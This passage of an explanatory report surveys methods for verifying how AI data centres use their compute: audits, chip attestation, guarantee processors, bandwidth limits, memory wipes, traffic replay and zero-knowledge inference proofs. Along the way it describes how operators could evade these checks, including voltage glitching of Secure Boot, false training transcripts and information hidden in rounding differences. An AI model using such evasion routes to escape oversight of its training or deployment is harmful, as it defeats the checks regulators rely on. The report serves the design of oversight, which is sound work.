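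Lifland divides the audit into two tasks. Auditors must check that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and that the company has no compute they cannot see. A perfect log is not enough for the second task, because it covers only the chips connected to it. The auditor has to compare the log with the chip register and with invoices for any chips the company rents elsewhere.

### What an error of 6% would mean

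Dean and Larsen accept that the basic scheme would not be robust against a company under pressure to cheat. They claim that added auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a scheme that has only been proposed, and their blog post says they are not very confident in any particular detail. They are also more cautious than the United Nations' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or in the near future.

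If the claim is right and means an error of 6% of all the company's compute, a fall in the capabilities share from 66% to 20% would be much larger than the error, so auditors could confirm that the company had changed course. A 15% cap would be harder to enforce, because a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

The same 6% error is far too large for the 10²⁶ FLOP rule. In a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 100 days. Accounts this inexact could therefore show where most of a large company's computing went and still miss an entire training run above the threshold.

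Converting different chips to one unit adds uncertainty. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 old chips and does research on 100,000 new ones. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research uses 67% of the compute, but if it counts as three, research uses 75%. For this reason, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

Some existing logs lack the detail needed to convert GPU-hours into FLOP. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page about one of its computing clusters, explains that the cluster's accounts record that a job used a GPU but not which model. The page reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year so far. The most the chips could have done in that time is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP if all were A100s, an older Nvidia model, or about 3 × 10²⁴ if all were H100s.

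Shares can also mislead when a company is growing. If the company in the example tripled its compute while cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20%, the amount of capabilities research would fall by only 9%. A rule meant to slow research has to limit the amount as well as the share.

### Who checks the auditors

Auditors would have to judge what counts as capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define it precisely. In a voluntary scheme, a dispute over the label affects only a published percentage, but under a legal cap, whoever settles it decides which research a company may do. A government that wanted to stop a particular project could have it classified as capabilities research. The definition should therefore be public, and companies should be able to appeal to someone outside the regulator.

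Companies could also pressure the auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to accept doubtful labels. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, but rules would then have to stop the regulator from choosing auditors who would pass on secrets.

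Publishing figures without an audit would achieve little. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and could directly verify 21% of them using only the material released with them. A published share of compute would be even harder for outsiders to verify, because the evidence is in a log that the public cannot see.

### Power meters and other outside measurements

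Inspectors can also take measurements without relying on the company's logs, most simply by metering electricity. A meter needs no access to code or data, and inspectors can attach one to an existing building. However, Heim and colleagues note that power use does not rise in simple proportion to computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing could have taken place.

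Better calibration may help with particular chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a test system of 16 H100s, meant to produce a tested way of estimating compute from power. The company promises to publish the failures that attackers find. Success on 16 chips would not show how well the method works on tens of thousands.

For now, a power meter is more useful for testing a specific claim than for measuring a total. Chips draw much more power when they are working than when they are idle. In the company with 500,000 H100s, the 7% counted as idle comes to 35,000 chips. If those chips were all in one building and its meter showed heavy power use, the auditor would have good reason to ask what they were doing. Records of network traffic can also help, because they show which computers exchanged data and so could have worked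 on the same job.

### The same total for different work

Even an exact total does not show what the compute was used for. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train one frontier model, to train a hundred models at 10²⁴ FLOP each, or to answer customers' questions. Running an ordinary language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters could process about 100 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ FLOP.

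Compute totals are enough to clear anyone whose chips could not have reached the threshold even at full speed. That includes nearly every business and university, and no one has to look at their work. Totals also show when a company's records don't account for all its chips.

Compute totals cannot confirm a large operator's claim that it only serves customers. More precise accounting would not help, because serving customers and training a frontier model can involve exactly the same number of operations. The operator has to offer some evidence about the workload itself.

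## Letting chips vouch for their own use

An AI chip handles all the code and data of its workload, so it could supply evidence about that workload without revealing the content. It might sign a statement such as "this chip did only inference in March" or "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train", which the operator would pass to the verifier. Chips on sale today can sign much simpler statements, mainly about their identity and the software they loaded.

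### From a factory key to a signed report

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip prepares for attestation. A security module inside the chip creates a pair of keys, usually at the factory. The private key stays in the module, and the maker vouches for the public one. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware (the low-level program that runs the device) to produce a "measurement". The module signs this measurement together with the verifier's random number, and the verifier checks the signed report against a list of approved firmware.

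A chip's report on its own use can't be trusted if someone can install firmware that gives a false measurement. Many devices therefore have Secure Boot, which rejects any firmware without the maker's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on Secure Boot. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check.

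A firmware measurement contains no information about training, so the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been working on ways to extend the signatures to the workload. In EQTY Lab's method, the hardware keys sign a record of the first software loaded, along with a temporary key that signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm which code ran on which data. A program in a trusted execution environment could instead check the logs and sign a certificate that the work passed, so that the auditor wouldn't need to see them.

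Petrie and Aarne point out that signed logs are hard to fake but do not stop a developer from running software that keeps no log. To rule out hidden work, the logs would have to account for all of every registered chip's time.

### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H100) and its later Blackwell chips offer "confidential computing", a trusted execution environment that extends to the graphics processor. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt data travelling between it and the server's main processor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, considers this enough to verify work of low sensitivity on a limited scale. It expects a scalable system for the most sensitive work to take a few years of intense effort.

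Frontier training is much harder to cover. Petrie and Aarne report that, as of April 2025, Nvidia's system worked only within a single server. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 29,000 chips, with eight per server, would need more than 3,600 separate attestations, none of which would show which servers had worked together. Chips in a training run also constantly exchange results. If the links between them are not encrypted, someone could read the weights in transit or add results from unrecorded chips.

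O'Gara and colleagues think that covering several chips at once would probably require encryption circuits on the fast links between them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Encrypted links would also help an auditor count the chips in a run, because each chip could block data exchange with any chip whose identity it had not checked. But parts often fail in large clusters, so the list of approved chips would keep changing.

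Confidential computing also wasn't designed for what a verifier needs. Customers typically use it to protect data from a cloud company that has little reason to take its own chips apart. In compute governance, the operator is under suspicion, and it has the building, the tools and plenty of time to tamper with the chips. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think such protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They would add tamper-evident seals, other sensors and intelligence work to guard against a state.

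### Shavit's snapshots

The idea of checking training through records on the chips goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a commitment to the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run that is detailed enough to show how those weights were produced. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large stock that leaves no records.

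Suppose an inspector selects chip 4471 and finds a hash from 3 March. The developer must produce a transcript that contains weights with the same hash, and the verifier then checks whether the run was declared and followed the rules. If the developer has no matching transcript, the inspector has found an unexplained workload without seeing any weights. The chip must take its snapshots at unpredictable times, or the developer could clear the memory just before each one.

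A matching hash proves that the developer has the right weights, but the transcript might still give a false history, such as a training run half as long as the real one. Shavit leaves the problem of detecting false transcripts to further research. The transcript also contains the code and data that the developer wants to protect, so whoever checks it needs a secure place to do so.

### How many chips to inspect

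As with missing chips, the inspector needs only a small random sample. If a share *p* of the chips worked on a hidden run, and the inspector accepts a chance *m* of missing it, the number of chips to inspect is

n = ln(m) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 5% chance of missing it.

| Company's stock | Length of the hidden run | Chips in the run | Share of the stock | Chips to inspect |
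|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 days | 29,000 | 29% | 9 |
| 100,000 H100s | 1 year | 7,900 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 500,000 H100s | 1 year | 7,900 | 1.6% | 189 |

A slow run is the hardest to find because it needs the fewest chips. A developer gains nothing by moving the run from chip to chip, since this spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips. Shavit reaches a similar scale, a few dozen chips a year for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 100,000 chips. But his guarantee covers only runs at least twice the threshold, so a government would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be sure of catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

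An annual inspection might not find a run until long after the developer had finished the model. To find one within a month, the inspector would have to examine 37 chips every month. That adds up to 444 a year, still less than half a percent of the company's stock. Each chip would also have to take at least one snapshot a month. The calculation assumes that the snapshots are intact, so the inspector must also check each selected chip for tampering.

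### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Shavit's scheme needs people to collect chips and check transcripts. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would automate most of this inside the data centre. The concept comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who developed it further with Petrie and colleagues for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to each AI chip or small group of chips.

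The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through it, and it can read some of the chip's memory. It checks the workload against a rule and signs the result. It could also repeat a small part of the chip's work to check that the chip computes what it appears to. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with about half a percent of the chip's computing power could double-check one of them.

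Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers. Data-centre owners can replace this card with one from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems. Governments that distrust Nvidia, or cannot get its help, could therefore have another manufacturer make the guarantee processor.

The enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key, and the device can no longer produce valid statements. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. It could also disable the AI chip permanently, but verification does not require this. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors visit, and operators could begin with seals and the security cameras that most data centres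 already have.

Comparable enclosures have protected small security devices for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken those four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear how well these devices would resist an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the enclosures to chips that give off far more heat.

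### From many receipts to one statement

The guarantee processors count computing with receipts, which are signed notes that accompany each intermediate result and record how much computing went into it. Suppose chip A spends 5 units of computing on a result and sends it to chip B, which spends 3 more and sends it back. Chip A then spends another 2, for a correct total of 10. If chip A's guarantee processor added B's total of 8 to the 5 and 2 that A had spent, it would count the first 5 twice and report 15. Receipts therefore have to record where the computing took place as well as the amount.

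In a run on 29,000 chips, the receipts would trace the finished model back to the random numbers that training started from. The guarantee processors would exchange the receipts in encrypted form, add up the computation used and compare it with the limit. The verifier would receive only the signed statement "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train". A developer could not restart the count by pausing for a month, because the earlier receipts would stay attached to the half-trained model.

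To comply with the 10²⁶ rule, an operator also has to show that it didn't use its chips for an undeclared run. Petrie and colleagues would have the receipts account for the chips' full capacity. For example, if the receipts for 72 million chip-hours show 40 million hours of serving customers, 20 million of training in small runs and 12 million idle, no time is left for a hidden run. The receipts would show whether a large operator is serving customers or training a frontier model, which compute totals can't show, and neither an auditor nor the regulator would have to read the workloads.

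### What the receipts miss

Petrie and colleagues leave several problems open. One is that a guarantee processor cannot detect what happened to data before it arrived. A developer might do part of the work on unmonitored chips and bring in the results, without receipts, disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable but do not claim to have solved it.

A developer could also divide a large model into parts that need little communication with one another. Two parts trained separately with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would both pass, despite using 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single model of the same size, and they would set the limits cautiously to account for these systems. They also suggest that developers report basic facts about every training run so that a regulator can notice groups of similar runs. This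 reporting would sacrifice some of the privacy that the hardware was meant to protect.

Some rules depend on facts that no chip can measure. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for an automatic test. To check compliance with such rules, a person would have to read the detailed receipts, perhaps in a supervised room. The guarantee processor is therefore best suited to narrow technical claims, such as that a training run stayed under a compute limit.

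### How close the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records are in the first group. Counting FLOP on the chip is in the third, "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne report a prototype flexHEG that measures a chip's power use, but it does much less than a device that reads the data passing through the chip.

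Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other on-chip counting methods. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters. He considers this the most vulnerable to cheating, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and made them accessible through firmware. The other method is to scatter as many as 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but one successful attack defeats it. Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

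He suggests starting with the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving guarantee processors for agreements between rivals. That seems sensible, although using Nvidia's counters would make the regulator dependent on Nvidia.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years once manufacturers began work, and older chips would remain in use for years after that. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which looks unachievable given Ansari's rating. They suggest that acceptable cost increases would be roughly 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulation requires the hardware and 20% with strong political support. This would add $12 million to $240 million to the $1.2 billion cost of the chips used in a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

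Some of the research has no clear end date, so money and factory time will not be enough. O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy specialists, ask which measurements would still identify training if the developer tried to disguise it. They also ask how trusted execution environments could work across many servers, and how to verify a dataset when only some of the chips handle it.

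### The firmware objection

A guarantee processor needs updates to fix security flaws and keep up with new training methods. Whoever can sign an update can also change what the processor reports. A processor that once reported only "below 10²⁶ FLOP" could be updated to record which datasets a company used or copy its customers' conversations. It is unusually well placed to do this because everything the chip receives or sends passes through it.

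In their flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner regularly installs new firmware, for example every three months. An owner who objected to a new reporting function could then refuse it only by losing the use of the chip.

Dalrymple originally proposed fixed limits on future rules. The device would reject any update that made it send information to an authority, no matter who had signed the update. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply them, then write the definitions into firmware that nobody could correct. The governments setting the rules would also have to agree to limit their own power. Requiring several states to approve each update is a more practical restraint, but it does not protect an owner from an update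 that all those states want.

Another reply is to publish the design. Outsiders could read the code of every update, and engineers could compare scans of randomly chosen processors with the published plans. The owner could also use attestation to confirm which firmware the device was running. An update that added surveillance would then be easy to discover. It would be harder to discover on current chips, because chipmakers generally keep their designs secret. Nvidia's graphics processors, for example, reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, and some of these run a management system with access to everything on the chip. However, publishing the design would not stop a government from requiring a surveillance update.

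Having both sides inspect the hardware addresses a different danger, a backdoor in the chip itself. Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from each side review the design, question every choice that has no good explanation, take sample components apart to compare them with the documents, and monitor the factories. Sampling is much less likely to detect a backdoor than to detect a large training run. If 10 devices out of 100,000 had a backdoor, perhaps because they were going to one particular laboratory, an inspector who examined 37 would have less than a 0.4% chance of finding one. Owners therefore need the right to take apart some of their own devices.

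The best protection is to let only the owner release reports. In the version that Petrie and colleagues favour for early use, the guarantee processor gives its signed certificate to the owner, who decides whether to send it. The device cannot force updates or contact an authority by itself. A government could still order the owner to hand over the certificate, or penalise a refusal, but the owner could challenge that demand in court. A direct tap on a data centre removes this safeguard. The owner must also be able to read the certificate before releasing it, because an encrypted one could contain anything.

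Petrie and colleagues add that devices limited to verification would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is their weakest argument, because even if a state can already monitor every data centre, a processor installed beside every chip would make that monitoring much cheaper.

An owner who declines a voluntary firmware update may keep a device with a known security flaw, and a dishonest owner could decline it in order to keep the flaw. The verifier should be free to reject certificates from outdated firmware, as long as the owner can keep using the chips and prove compliance in another way.

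## Checking samples of computation from outside the chip

Guarantee processors would take years to reach most data centres, and every party would have to trust whoever designed and built them. Some engineers would rather leave the AI chips unchanged and install equipment around them, on the network cables and in a separate room for checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres.

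Outside equipment also reduces dependence on the chipmaker. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips relies on keys that Nvidia vouches for, and a Chinese inspector in Tennessee would have little reason to trust Nvidia. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on the outline of a first system. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them using devices outside the chips and a small cluster that can send out very little data. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Plan A proposes several of the same methods. Cankaya calls the field tiny and short of money and skilled people, and most of the methods exist only as designs or small tests.

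### Slowing the cables

The least revealing method is to limit how fast data can enter and leave each rack, a cabinet that holds several dozen AI chips. Like the slow connections between Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips, this limit lets text through but slows training, mostly by delaying updates, which are the changes each rack has computed for the model's parameters.

An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a million megabytes (MB). If a device limits each rack to 10 MB a second, sending the update takes about 28 hours. The table compares this with two faster connections. Its inference figures come from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which estimates that a busy rack of 72 chips needs up to 6 MB a second for text and up to 60 MB a second for work with many images.

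| Speed limit for one rack | Time to send the update | Does text inference fit? | Does image-heavy inference fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | Yes | No |
| 125 MB a second | 2.2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 MB a second (one ordinary fast link) | 20 seconds | Yes | Yes |

Standard training sends an update after every step. If a step normally takes ten seconds, the 10 MB limit makes training about 10,000 times slower. But some training methods compress the updates and send them less often. A self-described non-expert on an online forum calculated that such methods might cut the slowdown to about tenfold. They extrapolated from a 72-billion-parameter model trained across 20 groups of chips, but a frontier run would need thousands of groups. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so the true slowdown is very uncertain.

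Lucid proposes limiting each rack to 125 MB a second, averaged over a minute, and using a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen rack, so that racks cannot easily pass work to one another. It estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Lucid used Anthropic's AI model Claude to produce the analysis behind the 350 figure. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

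The estimate also assumes a model with 60 trillion parameters, whose training data and working numbers would not fit in a single rack's memory. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP might train a model with only 500 billion parameters, which by Lucid's accounting would need about 4 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes (TB) of working memory. The penalty for breaking the 10²⁶ rule would therefore be smaller than 350, and Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier.

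Few measures protect privacy better than a speed limit. The device that enforces it only counts bytes, so it works on encrypted traffic and needs no access to weights or conversations, though it does record how busy each rack is. Two governments that distrust each other's equipment could each put a limiter on the same cable, and the stricter limit would apply. However, the operator can no longer fine-tune models, debug them freely or let them run web searches from inside the racks. These restrictions would be workable for sites that only serve customers, but not for a research laboratory.

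### Wiping the memory

A rack behind a slow cable could still build up changes to a model for weeks before sending them. Memory wipes would interrupt this. In a wipe, the operator overwrites everything in the rack's memory, proves that it has done so, and reloads only weights it committed to beforehand. If wipes come more often than every 28 hours, the rack in the example cannot send out a full update between them. The approved weights would have to come from a fast store inside the site, since loading them through the slow cable would also take 28 hours.

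To check that a rack's memory has been wiped, the verifier sends a short random seed, from which the rack's computers calculate enough data to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen places and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer, which is long enough to look up a value but too short to recalculate it. Correct answers within that time show that the new data has left almost no room for anything else. The operator must fill all the memory at the same time, because it could otherwise move old data from one disk to another.

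Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* projects from the hardware engineering firm's initial tests that fully wiping a GB200 unit, one of the server trays in a current Nvidia rack, would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without the disks. The engineers wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate the data for a wipe. They also filled a 1 TB disk and scaled the result up to 15 TB. Filling the disk took an hour and 35 minutes because it slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. The engineers have corrected the wipe times once, after finding that their first calculation left out part of the security requirement.

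A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of a rack's working time, which an operator might accept, but one of 24 hours would leave no working time. The disks therefore have to go elsewhere in the building, and Amodo has not yet worked out what such a data centre would look like. The verifier learns how much memory the rack has but nothing about what was in it.

### Recording the traffic and running it again

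*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a network tap on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps record hashes and times, and the operator keeps the traffic itself. They would let a site work at full speed.

When the verifier asks what produced a stretch of traffic, the operator usually answers by replay, which means rerunning a recorded sample of the computation to check that it was what the operator declared. Suppose a site answered a customer at 10:15. The operator gives the prompt, the model and the code to a replay machine, which generates the reply again. If the hash of that reply matches the tap's record, the declared job accounts for the traffic. If the rack had instead sent out part of a training update, an ordinary prompt and an approved model would not reproduce it.

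Replay works best when the replayed result matches the original exactly, but computer arithmetic can prevent this. AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on details such as how many requests the chip is handling at once. If a verifier has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator can hide information in them.

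An earlier remedy made the chips calculate the same way regardless of how many requests they processed together, but slowed them by about 20%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact matches using ordinary software, as long as the operator also records the number of requests processed together at each step of the computation. The experiments covered inference, not training, which involves many more chips and programs working together. Engineers disagree about how hard it would be to make a large training run repeatable.

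An exact match does not prove that the operator's account is true. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent a history that reproduces correctly, or present pieces of different training runs as one. They suggest extra conditions, such as using compute accounts to limit how much computing was available for a forgery, but say it is unclear which would be enough. Taps also cannot find undeclared data centres. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* mentions a pilot of taps and replay on one rack of H200s, which should give the first practical evidence.

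### Whose machine runs the replay

A verifier who owns the replay machine can read the program and weights and confirm that both are on an approved list. This is the strongest check, but it puts the operator's most valuable secrets and some customers' conversations on a machine that a rival controls.

The operator can slow the machine's outgoing connection, which protects model weights well but does little to protect ideas or conversations. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, while a 3,000-character page of notes on a new training method would take 24 seconds.

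If the operator owns the replay machine, it needs to share only commitments, but the verifier cannot tell which program ran. The verifier can confirm only outward properties, such as the size of the inputs and outputs, the time taken, and whether the same inputs give the same outputs again. A training program could pass that last test. A machine that both sides trusted would avoid this trade-off, but Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

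### Limits on each job

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a way to rule out frontier training by checking only outward properties of a site's work. The work is compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Answering a customer with a fixed model fits this description, but frontier training does not, because every step builds on the results of earlier steps.

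Suppose each job's input is limited to 4 MB, about the size of a million tokens of text. Training on a trillion tokens as a single job would need a million times as much. The operator could split the run into small jobs, but each job would then need the partly trained model as part of its input. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bytes of working data each, takes up 8 TB, so the operator would have to compress it by a factor of two million to fit within the limit.

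Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade them. The argument is theoretical, and limits used in practice would have to allow for images and video, which make legitimate inputs much larger. If the argument holds, the verifier never needs to see code, weights or conversations. The replay can run on a small machine belonging to the operator, and a time limit on that machine would cap the amount of computation in each job.

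### How few jobs to replay

The arithmetic for sampling chips also applies to jobs. If one job in 1,000 is false, replaying about 3,000 randomly chosen jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false job, whether the site did a million jobs or a billion. The operator must commit to its records before the verifier draws the sample, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* relies on this order to keep the amount of checking low.

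The amount of work an operator could hide depends on the cap on each job. A model with 500 billion parameters does about 10¹² operations per token, so a cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP would allow a job of about a million tokens. The table shows how much hidden work an operator could do before the chance of detection reaches 95%.

| Share of jobs replayed | False jobs | Most computing they could contain | Fraction of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
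|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 1 in 3,300 |

Without the cap, these numbers would mean little, because an operator could describe a month's work on thousands of chips as one job and hope the sample missed it.

If the verifier owned the machine, replaying a fixed share of jobs could expose a lot of people. At a site that answers 100 million requests a day, replaying one in 1,000 means replaying 100,000 conversations a day. Replaying a fixed number is better. With 3,000 replays a day, an operator who falsified 100,000 of those requests would still have a 95% chance of being caught the same day. Under the cap, the false jobs could contain at most 10²³ FLOP, so the operator would have to repeat this for 1,000 days to reach the threshold.

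A faulty chip can also cause a mismatch. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, honest operators will refuse to take part, but if operators can blame any mismatch on their hardware, the checks won't deter cheating. The verifier and the operator should agree beforehand on how to respond to a mismatch, perhaps starting with more replays from the same rack.

### Proving a reply without showing the model

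Zero-knowledge proofs could combine the precision of replaying a computation on the verifier's machine with much of the secrecy of replaying it on the operator's. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then creates a proof for a reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the uses Anthropic suggests include supporting regulators who allow only approved models.

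Anthropic and its partners tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| One-time preparation of the model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
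| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, so FlashProve is several thousand times faster. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second only by proving requests in batches. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival way to check inference, cites 58.8 seconds for proving a single request on its own.

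Proving every reply would take an impractical amount of computation, but a verifier needs only a sample. If a site spent 1% of its GPU time on proofs and the other 99% serving customers, it could prove about one request in 7,100 if each proof took 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary reply, or one in 9,300 if it took 94 times. At one in 9,300, an operator would have a 95% chance of being caught after about 28,000 false requests. This assumes that requests fit FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, which many real conversations exceed.

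Each proof also covers less than its size suggests. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, explains in *Sable* that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither setting confirms that the provider made its random choices honestly or detects when someone has cut a reply short.

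As built, the system protects the developer better than the customer. It hides the model's weights (though not its architecture), but anyone who checks a proof needs the prompt and the reply. A regulator that sampled real traffic would therefore read some real conversations. It could send its own test prompts instead, but these would show only that the site handled the regulator's requests honestly. Each proof also covers only one reply, so a regime would still need taps or compute accounts to track what else the chips were doing.

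FlashProve's security arguments are unusually well checked because the team wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. But Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match in every detail. The time taken to generate a proof might also leak something about the weights.

Proofs about training would be more useful for the 10²⁶ rule than proofs about replies. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to cover the amount of computing used in training.

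### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve does not prove the computation that companies normally run, because its proofs need whole-number arithmetic, in which every step has exactly one right answer. The team therefore converted Llama 4 Maverick into an integer version. Solberg reports that this version's top choice for the next token differs from that of the 16-bit floating-point model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences occur independently, the two versions have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout a 100-token reply.

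An honest company that served the ordinary model would therefore fail the test constantly. It could serve the integer version instead, with some loss of quality. FlashProve's developers did not measure that loss with the usual benchmarks. Solberg did so for Sable, which also uses integers, and found that two mid-sized models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now it suits only models whose weights are already public.

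Proving the floating-point arithmetic exactly seems to take far longer. In experiments with tiny models, the non-expert who estimated the tenfold slowdown found that such proofs took over a million times as long as running the model. In the same forum post, he or she estimated that if a verifier accepted the integer version's mismatches, each token could carry about 0.3 bits of hidden information. Both figures need confirmation on larger models.

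*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes instead that the company serve its ordinary model, with each proof checking a random sample of the steps behind a reply and allowing for normal rounding errors. Song reports a complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took about seven and a half minutes on a GPU. The default settings are meant to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but they tolerate one that skips just under half of the work. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, a company with 500,000 H100s could skip a tenth of its declared work and free 50,000 chips, more than enough for an undeclared 10²⁶ FLOP run.

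## Deciding whether anyone may switch chips off

Every check described so far ends in a report, for example that a chip has missed its pings or that a provider's records leave several million chip-hours unexplained. Under a regime that only reports, courts, inspectors or diplomats decide what to do next. Other proposals would add an off switch, a technical power to stop chips from working or to withhold the permission they need to work.

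### Warning and stopping in an emergency

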